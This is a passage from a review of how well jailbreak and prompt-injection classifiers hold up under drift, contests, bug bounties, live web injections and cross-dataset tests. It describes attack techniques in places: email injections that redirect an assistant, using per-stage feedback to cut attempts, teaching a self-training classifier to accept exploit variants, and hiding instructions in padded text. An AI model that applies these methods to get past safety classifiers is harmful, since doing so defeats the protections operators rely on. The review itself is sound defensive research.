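In four of the six rows, the self-trained classifier did worse than one that was never retrained. Every row except the first comes from a single run, so differences of half a point may be due to chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training did improve the classifier that started with one week of labels, from 95.5% to 97.3%. But human labels gave at least 99.6% wherever the researchers tried them, so the weakness lies in the labels the classifier makes for itself. An operator without human labels for later months would also have no direct way to tell which row matched its own situation.

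The share of attacks in the data may matter even more. Attacks make up about 17% of JailbreaksOverTime, which breaks the third *TESSERACT* rule. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the classifier mislabels about 20 harmless prompts as jailbreaks, alongside nearly 3,900 correctly labelled jailbreaks. In a service with 100 attacks among a million conversations, it would mislabel about 1,000 harmless prompts and correctly label at most 100 jailbreaks. More than 90% of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the next classifier's training data would then be harmless.

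*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes a similar problem with DroidEvolver, an Android malware classifier that also trained on its own labels. When later researchers corrected biases in its test, including an unrealistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps, its performance dropped suddenly as it learned from its own errors. An improved version still deteriorated quickly. Alam and colleagues got better results partly by requiring different levels of confidence for malicious and harmless labels, since malware changes faster than ordinary apps. Piet and colleagues saw no such collapse, but they didn't test self-training at a realistic base rate.

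### Testing what a suspected jailbreak does

A jailbreak with unfamiliar wording still has to make a model give harmful answers. Active monitoring looks for that effect, and needs no labelled jailbreaks to train on. It works in three steps:

1. OpenAI's moderation classifier checks the model's reply to each prompt. If the reply looks harmless, the process stops.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, separates the suspected exploit from the harmful request and replaces the request with a blank. It did this correctly in 95% of cases.
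3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the blank, one at a time, and sends them to Mistral. Each asks for a different type of harm. If the replies contain at least five types, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm rather than harmful replies avoids a common error. With a long single-purpose prompt, a model may ignore the new request and answer the original one again. All ten replies can then be harmful, but they contain the same type of harm, so the prompt scores one out of ten.

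At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful reply and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The 0.2% for self-training also counts every attempt, so it should be compared with the 18.5%. Piet and colleagues argue that missing a jailbreak that doesn't work does little harm, and that an effective one will be caught when somebody uses it again. But some of the misses were effective exploits paired with a mild request, and catching the next use does not stop the first. The method also depends on the moderation classifier recognising a harmful reply, so an answer in code words could end the process at the first step.

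Active monitoring did much better on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers used two programs, AutoDAN and GCG, to generate jailbreaks unlike any in the dataset. Among the attacks that drew a harmful reply, the results were:

| Attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the self-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

These attacks were built in the lab, and Piet and colleagues left such methods out of the main dataset because they considered them rare in practice. The table is good evidence that a self-trained classifier can fail badly when attacks change abruptly. It doesn't show how often the public's attacks change that abruptly, and the 2023 data contain no clear example.

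Active monitoring can also catch jailbreaks that the self-trained classifier misses. Of those missed jailbreaks, 57% produced a harmful reply, and active monitoring caught 75% of these. However, a miss rate of 0.2% amounts to only about eight attacks in the whole dataset, so these percentages are based on very few cases. The researchers suggest passing the jailbreaks that active monitoring catches to human analysts, who could add them to the training data with the correct labels that self-training lacks.

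### What changes when attackers meet the classifier

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the classifier or don't adapt to it. This was true in 2023 because the classifier didn't exist yet. People on JailbreakChat were voting for exploits that worked against the chatbots of the time, so the 5.5% measures how attacks changed while people tried to get past those chatbots' own defences.

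Once a service blocks prompts with the classifier, the exploits it recognises stop working, so visitors would vote them down and those it misses would rise to the top of the page. Someone with no technical skill could then work down the list. If each exploit had an independent 5.5% chance of getting past the classifier, a person who tried ten would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through. With a 0.3% chance per exploit, that would fall to 3%. Real exploits resemble one another, so their chances aren't independent, but the miss rate per prompt still understates what a persistent user can do.

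Self-training has a further weakness because it adds each missed attack to the training data as a harmless prompt. An attacker who found one exploit could send many variations of it and teach the classifier to accept them. The simulation includes no such attacker, so the low miss rates for self-training are best read as results for people who copy public jailbreaks without noticing that a classifier is blocking them. Piet and colleagues also note that the multi-turn and single-purpose attacks they left out may drift differently.

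### Dated tests since 2025

The more recent *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, Sangfor found 15 kinds of threat that it needed to add to the classifier. The researchers chose six to study in detail and built test sets mainly from customers' live traffic. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

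| Threat | March classifier | After the update for that threat |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 |

The researchers picked threats that had got past the classifier, so the low scores don't measure how well it worked overall. They show that large gaps can open within three months. Public benchmarks would have given little warning, since the scores of the March classifier and the final version differ by about three points or less across six of them.

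The March classifier caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling. It caught 97% of harmful role-play requests, but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

Three of the six threats involve subjects the classifier had never learned to treat as harmful, and the requests look ordinary. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes. This assumption is reasonable for reusable jailbreaks, but an operator's rules can change when a customer or regulator objects to something new. Self-training cannot teach the classifier a new rule, because the labels it trains on follow the old one.

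Sangfor therefore keeps people in the process. Its security team confirms each new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples from these. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when the team did everything by hand. The system handled 14 of the 15 threats and failed on an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples. Ming and colleagues say they kept the human check because it makes the training data hard to poison.

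They also tried *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system that looks for unusual prompts and learns from them. In its original test, it faced ten types of attack in sequence and learned new types without forgetting the earlier ones. On Sangfor's traffic, its F1 was 94.5 for role-play but only 18.8 for misinformation about territorial sovereignty, because those prompts didn't look unusual and so didn't trigger any learning.

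Other recent work relies on simulated drift. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) held back categories of harm from a dataset and added them to recorded traffic on a fixed schedule, and it notes that drift in live deployment remains untested. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares a classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. The alarm detected 86.8% of the simulated changes without a false alarm on matching unchanged data. But most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which is far more obvious than a few new jailbreaks among a million conversations. A jailbreak that the classifier scores as harmless would barely change the scores.

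Classifiers in related fields have lost accuracy at very different rates. *DRIFT* (2026) found that classifiers for the web addresses malware generates to contact its operators deteriorated quickly within a year or two, even when recently trained. But the classifier in *PP3D* (2025), which recognises manipulative web pages from their appearance, still caught 97.8% of attacks from campaigns collected well after its training data, at a 1% false-positive rate. Nine months of jailbreaks from 2023 are too narrow a sample to predict how fast another classifier will deteriorate, or to set a retraining schedule in 2026.

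## Attacks from contests, bug bounties and live web pages

The forum jailbreaks of 2023 show little about how a classifier performs once attackers adapt to it. Contests and bug bounties can show more, because they pay people to beat a particular system. Live web pages contain prompt injections that nobody wrote for a test.

### An email contest with known defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. Each entry was a single email to the assistant's user, which the assistant read along with other emails when the user asked for a summary or asked about a project. An entry succeeded if the assistant then sent an email the user had not requested, with specified wording, to a specified address. In one of the four scenarios, that email had to contain a profit forecast from elsewhere in the inbox.

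The organisers tried five defences:

- Prompt Shield, a commercial Microsoft classifier, reads the text of the emails.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, and flags signs that its task has changed.
- The "LLM judge" is a language model with instructions to look for injections.
- Spotlighting is not a classifier. It marks the emails as data and tells the model to ignore any instructions in them.
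- The last defence combined the other four.

The contest had 40 levels, counting each of the two models under attack, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, separately. Microsoft's published rules allowed teams of up to five people and one entry a minute, and the prizes totalled $10,000. Participants knew which defence each level used and how it worked, and failed entries carried no penalty.

The first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, drew 621 participants and 370,724 entries. The organisers then strengthened the defences and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. A second phase in March and April brought 218 more participants and 90,916 entries. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports full success for 0.81% of the cleaned data from the first phase and 0.34% from the second.

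These percentages are a poor guide to what a determined team can do. The table gives the share of teams that eventually beat each defence in the profit-forecast scenario with GPT-4o-mini, and the average number of failed entries before a first success across all scenarios.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Entries before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
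| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | – |

At one entry a minute, 89 attempts take about an hour and a half and 506 take more than eight hours. The averages exclude teams that never succeeded and hide enormous differences between teams.

### How feedback helps an attacker

After each entry, the website reported separately whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the defence had missed it, whether the assistant had tried to send an email, and whether the address and wording were right. Participants got all these results even when a classifier had flagged the entry.

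Attackers need far fewer attempts when they get a separate answer for each stage. Suppose an attack needs the right choice at three stages, with ten options at each. Someone who learns only whether the whole attack worked may have to try all 1,000 combinations, but someone who gets an answer for each stage needs at most 30 attempts.

The stages in the contest were not independent, which made the contest harder. In the first phase, the assistant tried to send an email in response to about 19% of the entries that a defence flagged, but only 4% of those that no defence flagged. Wording forceful enough to redirect the model seems to be easier to detect. Part of the difference has other causes. Some participants sent harmless emails to see how a classifier reacted, and the levels with only Spotlighting had no classifier to flag anything.

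Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran each classifier on every entry that had made the assistant try to send an email, whether or not the entry had been aimed at that classifier.

| Classifier | Caught, first-phase attacks | Caught, second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
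| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The text classifier caught far fewer of the later attacks, and updating it recovered only about six or seven points. Attacks are hard to detect from their wording because ordinary work emails are also full of instructions. One successful entry reads like a hurried note from a colleague who offers pizza and beer in return for sending a confirmation. TaskTracker, which measures the text's effect on the model instead of its wording, did better on the later attacks.

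The LLM judge caught 99.4% of the replayed attacks, yet 32% of teams beat it. The two figures are compatible because many of the replayed attacks had been written to beat something else, and a team needed only one success in hundreds of attempts. The judge also flagged 5% of 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, while the text classifier flagged none and all the defences together flagged 10%. Nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase, but few offices would accept a filter that stopped 10% of their real email.

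### What prizes and fixed targets do to the attacks

Contest entries share features that ordinary attacks lack. Almost every participant was trying to trigger the same action, so a classifier trained on the entries could learn to look for the contest's address and wording, much as a simple rule could recognise the fixed strings in AgentDojo. The scoring also drew participants to levels that few teams had solved, because each additional team that solved a level cut that level's value for everyone by 15%. A criminal would instead look for the easiest profitable target.

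Participants also didn't risk losing an account or being prosecuted, so they could keep trying after hundreds of failures. Some entries were not attacks. A language model used to label the first phase's prompts detected no clear injection in about a fifth of them.

Real attackers would rarely get such detailed feedback on somebody else's inbox, but they might be able to read the assistant's replies, which contest participants could not. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the grand prize winner points out that an attacker would test on their own accounts first.

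The contest entries are still a much harder test than the template attacks in older benchmarks, at least for models. GPT-5 obeyed 22.8% of the contest attacks when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them, compared with at most 0.2% of the attacks in the agent benchmarks they cite. The tasks also differ, so the gap may not be entirely due to people having written the contest attacks.

### Paid jailbreaks and the SusFactor classifier

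0DIN, a bug-bounty platform with Mozilla staff, pays security researchers for jailbreaks that work on commercial models and markets the collection as its Threat Feed. A bounty rewards novelty, so the feed contains expert attacks on many targets and few copies of common attacks. In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues trained a classifier of the same name on 68,935 examples, 3,426 of them from the feed. Most of the rest came from WildJailbreak and WildChat.

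They tested it on two public benchmarks:

| Classifier | JailbreakBench: attacks missed | JailbreakBench: false-positive rate | WildGuardTest: attacks missed | WildGuardTest: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusFactor | 12.1% | 9.0% | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 23.7% | 4.0% | 72.4% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 32.8% | 17.5% | 55.8% | 8.5% |
| Mistral moderation | 7.7% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
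| Llama Guard 3 | 7.1% | 23.0% | 34.9% | 3.8% |
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 45.0% | 15.0% | 5.4% |

SusFactor had the highest AUC on JailbreakBench, 0.954, but Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.946, and the difference may be due to chance. On WildGuardTest, WildGuard missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

Both benchmarks come from outside the feed, and a search for overlapping text found nothing that affected the scores. But researchers built both, and Silverstein and colleagues report no test on held-out feed submissions, later submissions or live traffic. Their results can't show how well a classifier trained on this year's paid attacks would catch next year's, let alone attacks by ordinary users.

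Their main evidence for the feed comes from retraining the classifier without it. The share of JailbreakBench attacks it missed rose from 12.1% to 77.5%. Part of that rise comes from the threshold, since the retrained classifier flagged almost nothing, harmful or harmless. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell from 0.954 to 0.733, so the feed clearly helped.

It is less clear that the benefit came from the attacks being "real-world". The losses were greatest on jailbreaks that end in a string of gibberish found by a computer search, where the second classifier missed 85% to 96% of attacks. On fluent jailbreaks rewritten by a language model, misses rose only from 11.6% to 31.9%. The feed contains gibberish attacks of the same style, so it may have supplied a type that the other training data lacked. Adding a few thousand such attacks from public sources would have tested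 this. The comparison also used a single training run per version.

All five authors work for 0DIN, which has a commercial interest in showing that its feed is valuable and invites readers to try SusFactor on their own traffic. But 0DIN also calculates that if 1% of inputs were attacks, only about 9% of SusFactor's alarms would be real. It says that the classifier covers only English and doesn't handle instructions hidden in documents.

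### Injections on live web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 telltale phrases. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers then reviewed the matches by hand, taking similar ones in groups. More than half of the 27,860 matches were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million pages searched. This is a minimum, because the search could find only injections that used a known phrase.

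Two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. Most of these would do little harm to an ordinary user:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

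Some injections have more than one aim. Those in the largest group mostly tell the system to produce nonsense, such as a long list of random numbers. Website owners put most of the injections on their own sites, often hidden from human visitors. Just 54 templates account for 95% of all the injections.

Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 language models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. The models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received plain text and about 1% or less in the other formats, although the smaller models could not answer when given some of the longer formats. The test did not include a separate classifier. The researchers had considered using classifiers to search for injections but found them too expensive to run on over a billion pages.

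Google scanned the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge the matches, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to rank higher in search results and warnings meant to keep AI systems away, along with a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also searched for trigger phrases and found both harmless and malicious injections.

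All these searches depend on familiar wording, so they would have missed the email about pizza and beer and any other injection that reads like normal text. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, where an AI agent may have access to private messages. The surveys are good evidence that crude injections are already common enough to collect, but much weaker evidence that careful ones are rare.

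### Classifiers scored on live injections

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, scored classifiers on injections from live pages. The pages came from the traffic of a deployed AI browser agent between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers took about 603,000 pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged and added pages that matched a list of keyword patterns. Three language models then voted on whether each page contained an injection. After further checks, 32,187 injections remained. The researchers kept the injections word for word but rewrote the pages around them to protect privacy, and made a clean copy of each page for comparison.

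Only 58,036 candidate pages passed the vote. Even if the browser's classifier had flagged all of them, at most about 11% of its flags would have been correct by that standard, which is an example of the base-rate problem in a working product.

On the HTML test pages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks but flagged 14.3% of the clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on other pages from the same collection, caught about 98% of the attacks and flagged 1.4% of the clean pages. The test pages also include some older laboratory injections, and the scores combine both kinds, so they don't show whether the live attacks were harder to catch.

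The selection probably makes the scores too high. An attack that both the browser's classifier and the keywords missed could not enter the collection, which is another case of verification bias. GPT-5.5 was one of the three voters and also one of the classifiers tested, so the vote tended to remove attacks that GPT-5.5 would have missed. Some of the injections may also not be hostile, since some imitate the InjecAgent benchmark, which suggests that people were testing the browser.

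### Rewriting live injections to beat a classifier

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of adaptation on their own classifier. They used a program that took an injection from the collection, tried it on an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and rewrote it after each failure. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the original injections. The table shows the share of 1,024 tasks in which an attack succeeded.

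| Attempts allowed | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

A test on fixed attacks would have missed nearly all of this risk, because the original injections seldom worked even without a classifier, while most of the rewritten ones worked with one in place. The program had unusually good conditions, since it could reset the agent after every attempt, read the agent's response and learn which part of the goal the attempt had missed. Someone who plants text on a web page and waits for strangers to visit can't do any of this with the visitors' agents, but could install the same browser and practise on it.

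The classifier did slow the program down, raising its average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0. It also blocked 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent completed 91.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.9%.

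## Classifiers tested on datasets missing from their training

BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 98% of the attacks on its test pages, but most of those pages came from the same collection as its training data. A score like this doesn't show how well a classifier would do on text that others gathered for another purpose. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the difference using 18 public datasets, by testing classifiers on datasets left out of their training.

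The datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections in emails and tool results, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text such as Enron office emails.

Fomin's classifiers take as input a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. For each prompt, the main classifier uses the 4,096 numbers that the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces at the end of the user's message. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

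### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers usually test a misuse classifier by cross-validation. They shuffle the prompts from all the datasets together, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Each dataset therefore supplies both training and test prompts.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing keeps each dataset whole. The result for dataset i is:

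LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on all the others, and M is a measure such as accuracy or AUC.

Suppose there are three datasets of 1,000 prompts each: harmless office emails, jailbreaks, and a mixture of customer questions and injections. In cross-validation, each classifier trains on about 800 prompts from every dataset and can learn that anything resembling an office email is harmless. That rule gives the right answer for every email in the test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, one classifier trains on the jailbreaks and the mixture and is tested on the emails. A second classifier is tested on the jailbreaks and a third on the mixture, each after training on the other two datasets.

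Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets because they used the same password prompt, which left 17 rounds of testing. The gap appeared with all four language models:

| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

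The lower AUCs combine scores from 17 classifiers, and a score of 0.3 may mean something different for each. Such mismatches can lower the combined AUC even if each classifier ranks the prompts in its own test correctly. They also matter in practice, because an operator must choose a threshold before seeing new data. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

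Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without the rest of each dataset in training. The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences between them are unreliable.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | Password extraction, all attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
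| qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | Office emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Leaving the Enron emails out of training raised the false-positive rate on them from 0.8% to 17.4%. Most of the remaining training emails were attacks from the email contest and a benchmark called BIPIA, so the classifier may have learned to treat email itself as suspicious. Results on Safeguard hardly changed, perhaps because other datasets contain similar prompts. The 2.5-point gap on Deepset amounts to about three prompts, since its official test set has only 116.

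Results also varied within a single type of attack. The classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, which are hidden in tool results, but the version built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can label their text correctly by recognising which dataset it came from, which researchers call a shortcut. In mosscap, for example, every prompt is labelled an attack and begins with the same instruction to protect the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier could score perfectly on mosscap by recognising that instruction, without learning anything about how people try to extract passwords.

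The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a longer list of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. With the raw activations as input, it was right 89.1% of the time.

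To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when each dataset was left out:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight without dataset i / weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight is 4 in the full classifier and falls to 1 when the mosscap dataset is left out of training, its retention is at most 0.25. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 with Llama-3.1-8B and 22 with Gemma-3-27B. The share of features counted as unstable depends heavily on this cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7.

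But removing the 14 unstable features lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the unstable features cause the gap. Showing that a dataset can be recognised also doesn't prove that the attack classifier recognises it. Part of the gap arises because leaving out a dataset can remove a whole type of attack from the training data. Mosscap was the only dataset devoted to password extraction, so without it the classifier had almost no chance to learn about those attacks. When Fomin left out both datasets of harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

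In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of shortcuts. They also trained classifiers on activations, but trained each one on only one set of attacks and one set of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on prompts from the same sources, but 56 to 99 percentage points lower on two unseen sets of attacks. This was a harder test than Fomin's, where each classifier was trained on at least 16 datasets.

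Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of the attacks while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they flagged at most 17%. A simple classifier that counts only words and short phrases did nearly as well as the activation classifiers on familiar datasets. When asked directly, the language models themselves correctly classified at least 96% of the prompts in each of four datasets, so the activation classifiers failed to use information available in the models.

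Shortcuts can affect a classifier's score even on a dataset it never trained on. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for detecting misuse. A small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful prompts in the first run, but another Mistral model had written some of those prompts. After the researchers paraphrased the 380 machine-written prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They suspect that the small model had been detecting the style of a related model.

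### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on particular datasets, six with Llama-3.1-8B and one with Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 patterns of activation that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
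| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks against harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Remove the 22 unstable features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The main classifier already balanced attacks against harmless prompts, so balancing them again unsurprisingly made no difference. Fomin tuned the methods reasonably but not exhaustively, and better settings might help somewhat.

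Removing the patterns that identify the dataset did the most harm, raising accuracy on the contest emails by 21.4 points but lowering it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random patterns changed almost nothing. The same activations therefore seem to help identify both datasets and attacks, which would explain why it is hard to remove one kind of information without losing the other. For example, injections in tool results look different from office emails.

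### Released classifiers on the same attacks

Fomin also tested classifiers that anyone can download and Llama-3.1-8B acting as a judge. The table gives the percentage of attacks each caught. Fomin's own classifier was not trained on the dataset being tested, and its threshold was 0.9.

| Type of attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama as judge | ProtectAI v2 | Deepset v2 | Fomin's classifier |
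|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 73.6 | 96.6 | 59.5 |
| Injections in emails and documents | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 8.0 | >99.9 | 53.1 |
| Injections in tool results | – | – | 21.5 | – | – | 91.5 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.7 |
| False-positive rate | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 82.4 | 3.7 |

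Deepset's classifier caught nearly every attack but also flagged more than 80% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI trained its classifier to detect prompt injections, so its failure to catch direct harmful requests is less worrying than its 8% detection rate for injections in emails and documents. Llama Guard specialises in harmful requests instead, and it did best on attacks that contained an openly harmful request.

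How Fomin's classifier compares with others depends on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 3%, it caught 60.4% of the injections in emails and documents, more than twice as many as Llama Guard. At Prompt Guard 2's much stricter rate of 0.4%, it caught only 20.5% of them, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. It also did worse than Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks and password extraction at that rate.

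On a smaller sample, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of injections, depending on which of four versions of its instructions it was given. With the version that reached 93%, which told it to act as a security analyst, the judge also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several types of classifier on three public datasets and tested them on three unseen combinations. No type was best on all three combinations. A simple word-frequency classifier remained competitive when the harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking words.

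In *BELLS-O*, PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose language model caught more than 69.2%. The language models were at a disadvantage because they had instructions to look for harm rather than injections. The two injection datasets had also been public for years, so developers could have trained on them. On jailbreaks, every specialised classifier flagged more than 25% of harmless requests in jailbreak templates. Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of those harmless requests. An operator who wants to block jailbreak templates whatever they contain would count many of these flags as correct.

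Companies have begun to use leave-one-dataset-out testing. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) include it in an evaluation of their own company's classifier on 16 public benchmarks. They use one threshold for every benchmark instead of choosing the best for each. However, their headline scores, with an F1 above 98%, come from ordinary cross-validation. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, the classifier did much worse than average on a benchmark with an unusual role-playing format.

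### Attacks that classifiers score as almost certainly harmless

Some products use a classifier's score as a measure of confidence, for example by sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer. This works only if the attacks a classifier misses tend to have middling scores. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) tested this assumption with ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2.

For each classifier, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset dataset, then applied it unchanged to all the test sets. The injections in documents either inserted harmful text, such as a scam, or hijacked the task, for instance by telling the model to answer in emoji or in code.

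| Test | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: deepset injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Missed: harmful text in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Missed: hijacking instructions in documents | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Missed: jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Wrongly flagged: harmless documents | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| Wrongly flagged: harmless prompts with trigger words | 46% | 19% | 13% |

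All three classifiers missed more than half of the attacks in deepset itself, so moving to another dataset can't explain all the errors. They did much better on the jailbreaks, which were probably closer to their training data. The thresholds are also fragile, since only about four of deepset's 399 harmless prompts scored above each one.

Biswas measured confidence as one minus the average score of the missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. This is partly because the thresholds were low. Prompt Guard 2's larger version had a threshold of 0.004, so its confidence on any missed attack was at least 99.6% by this measure. But the missed attacks generally scored well below the thresholds, at about 0.001 to 0.007 on average. A rule that sends uncertain cases to reviewers would let nearly all of these attacks through.

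Calibration error, a common check on confidence scores, can hide the problem. It measures how far scores differ from the actual share of attacks, and 0 is ideal. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had an error of only 0.062 on the set with harmful text in documents. But the set contained 778 harmless documents and 60 attacks, so a classifier that scored everything zero would have an error of about 0.07. On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's error was 0.907.

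All three classifiers still missed at least 96% of the hijacking instructions when Biswas set a new threshold using the harmless documents, again allowing 1% false positives. The classifiers scored the harmless documents and the attacks so similarly that no threshold could separate them well. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, missed 80.5% of the hijacking instructions at the threshold carried over from deepset, but its AUC of 0.909 suggests that a better threshold would have caught many more.

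Surrounding text helped hide attacks from the ProtectAI classifier. The same instructions scored 0.52 on average when alone and 0.07 inside a document. Padding the instructions with 600 characters of ordinary text lowered the score to 0.007, while the same amount of meaningless text raised it to 0.60, so the added length did not cause the drop.

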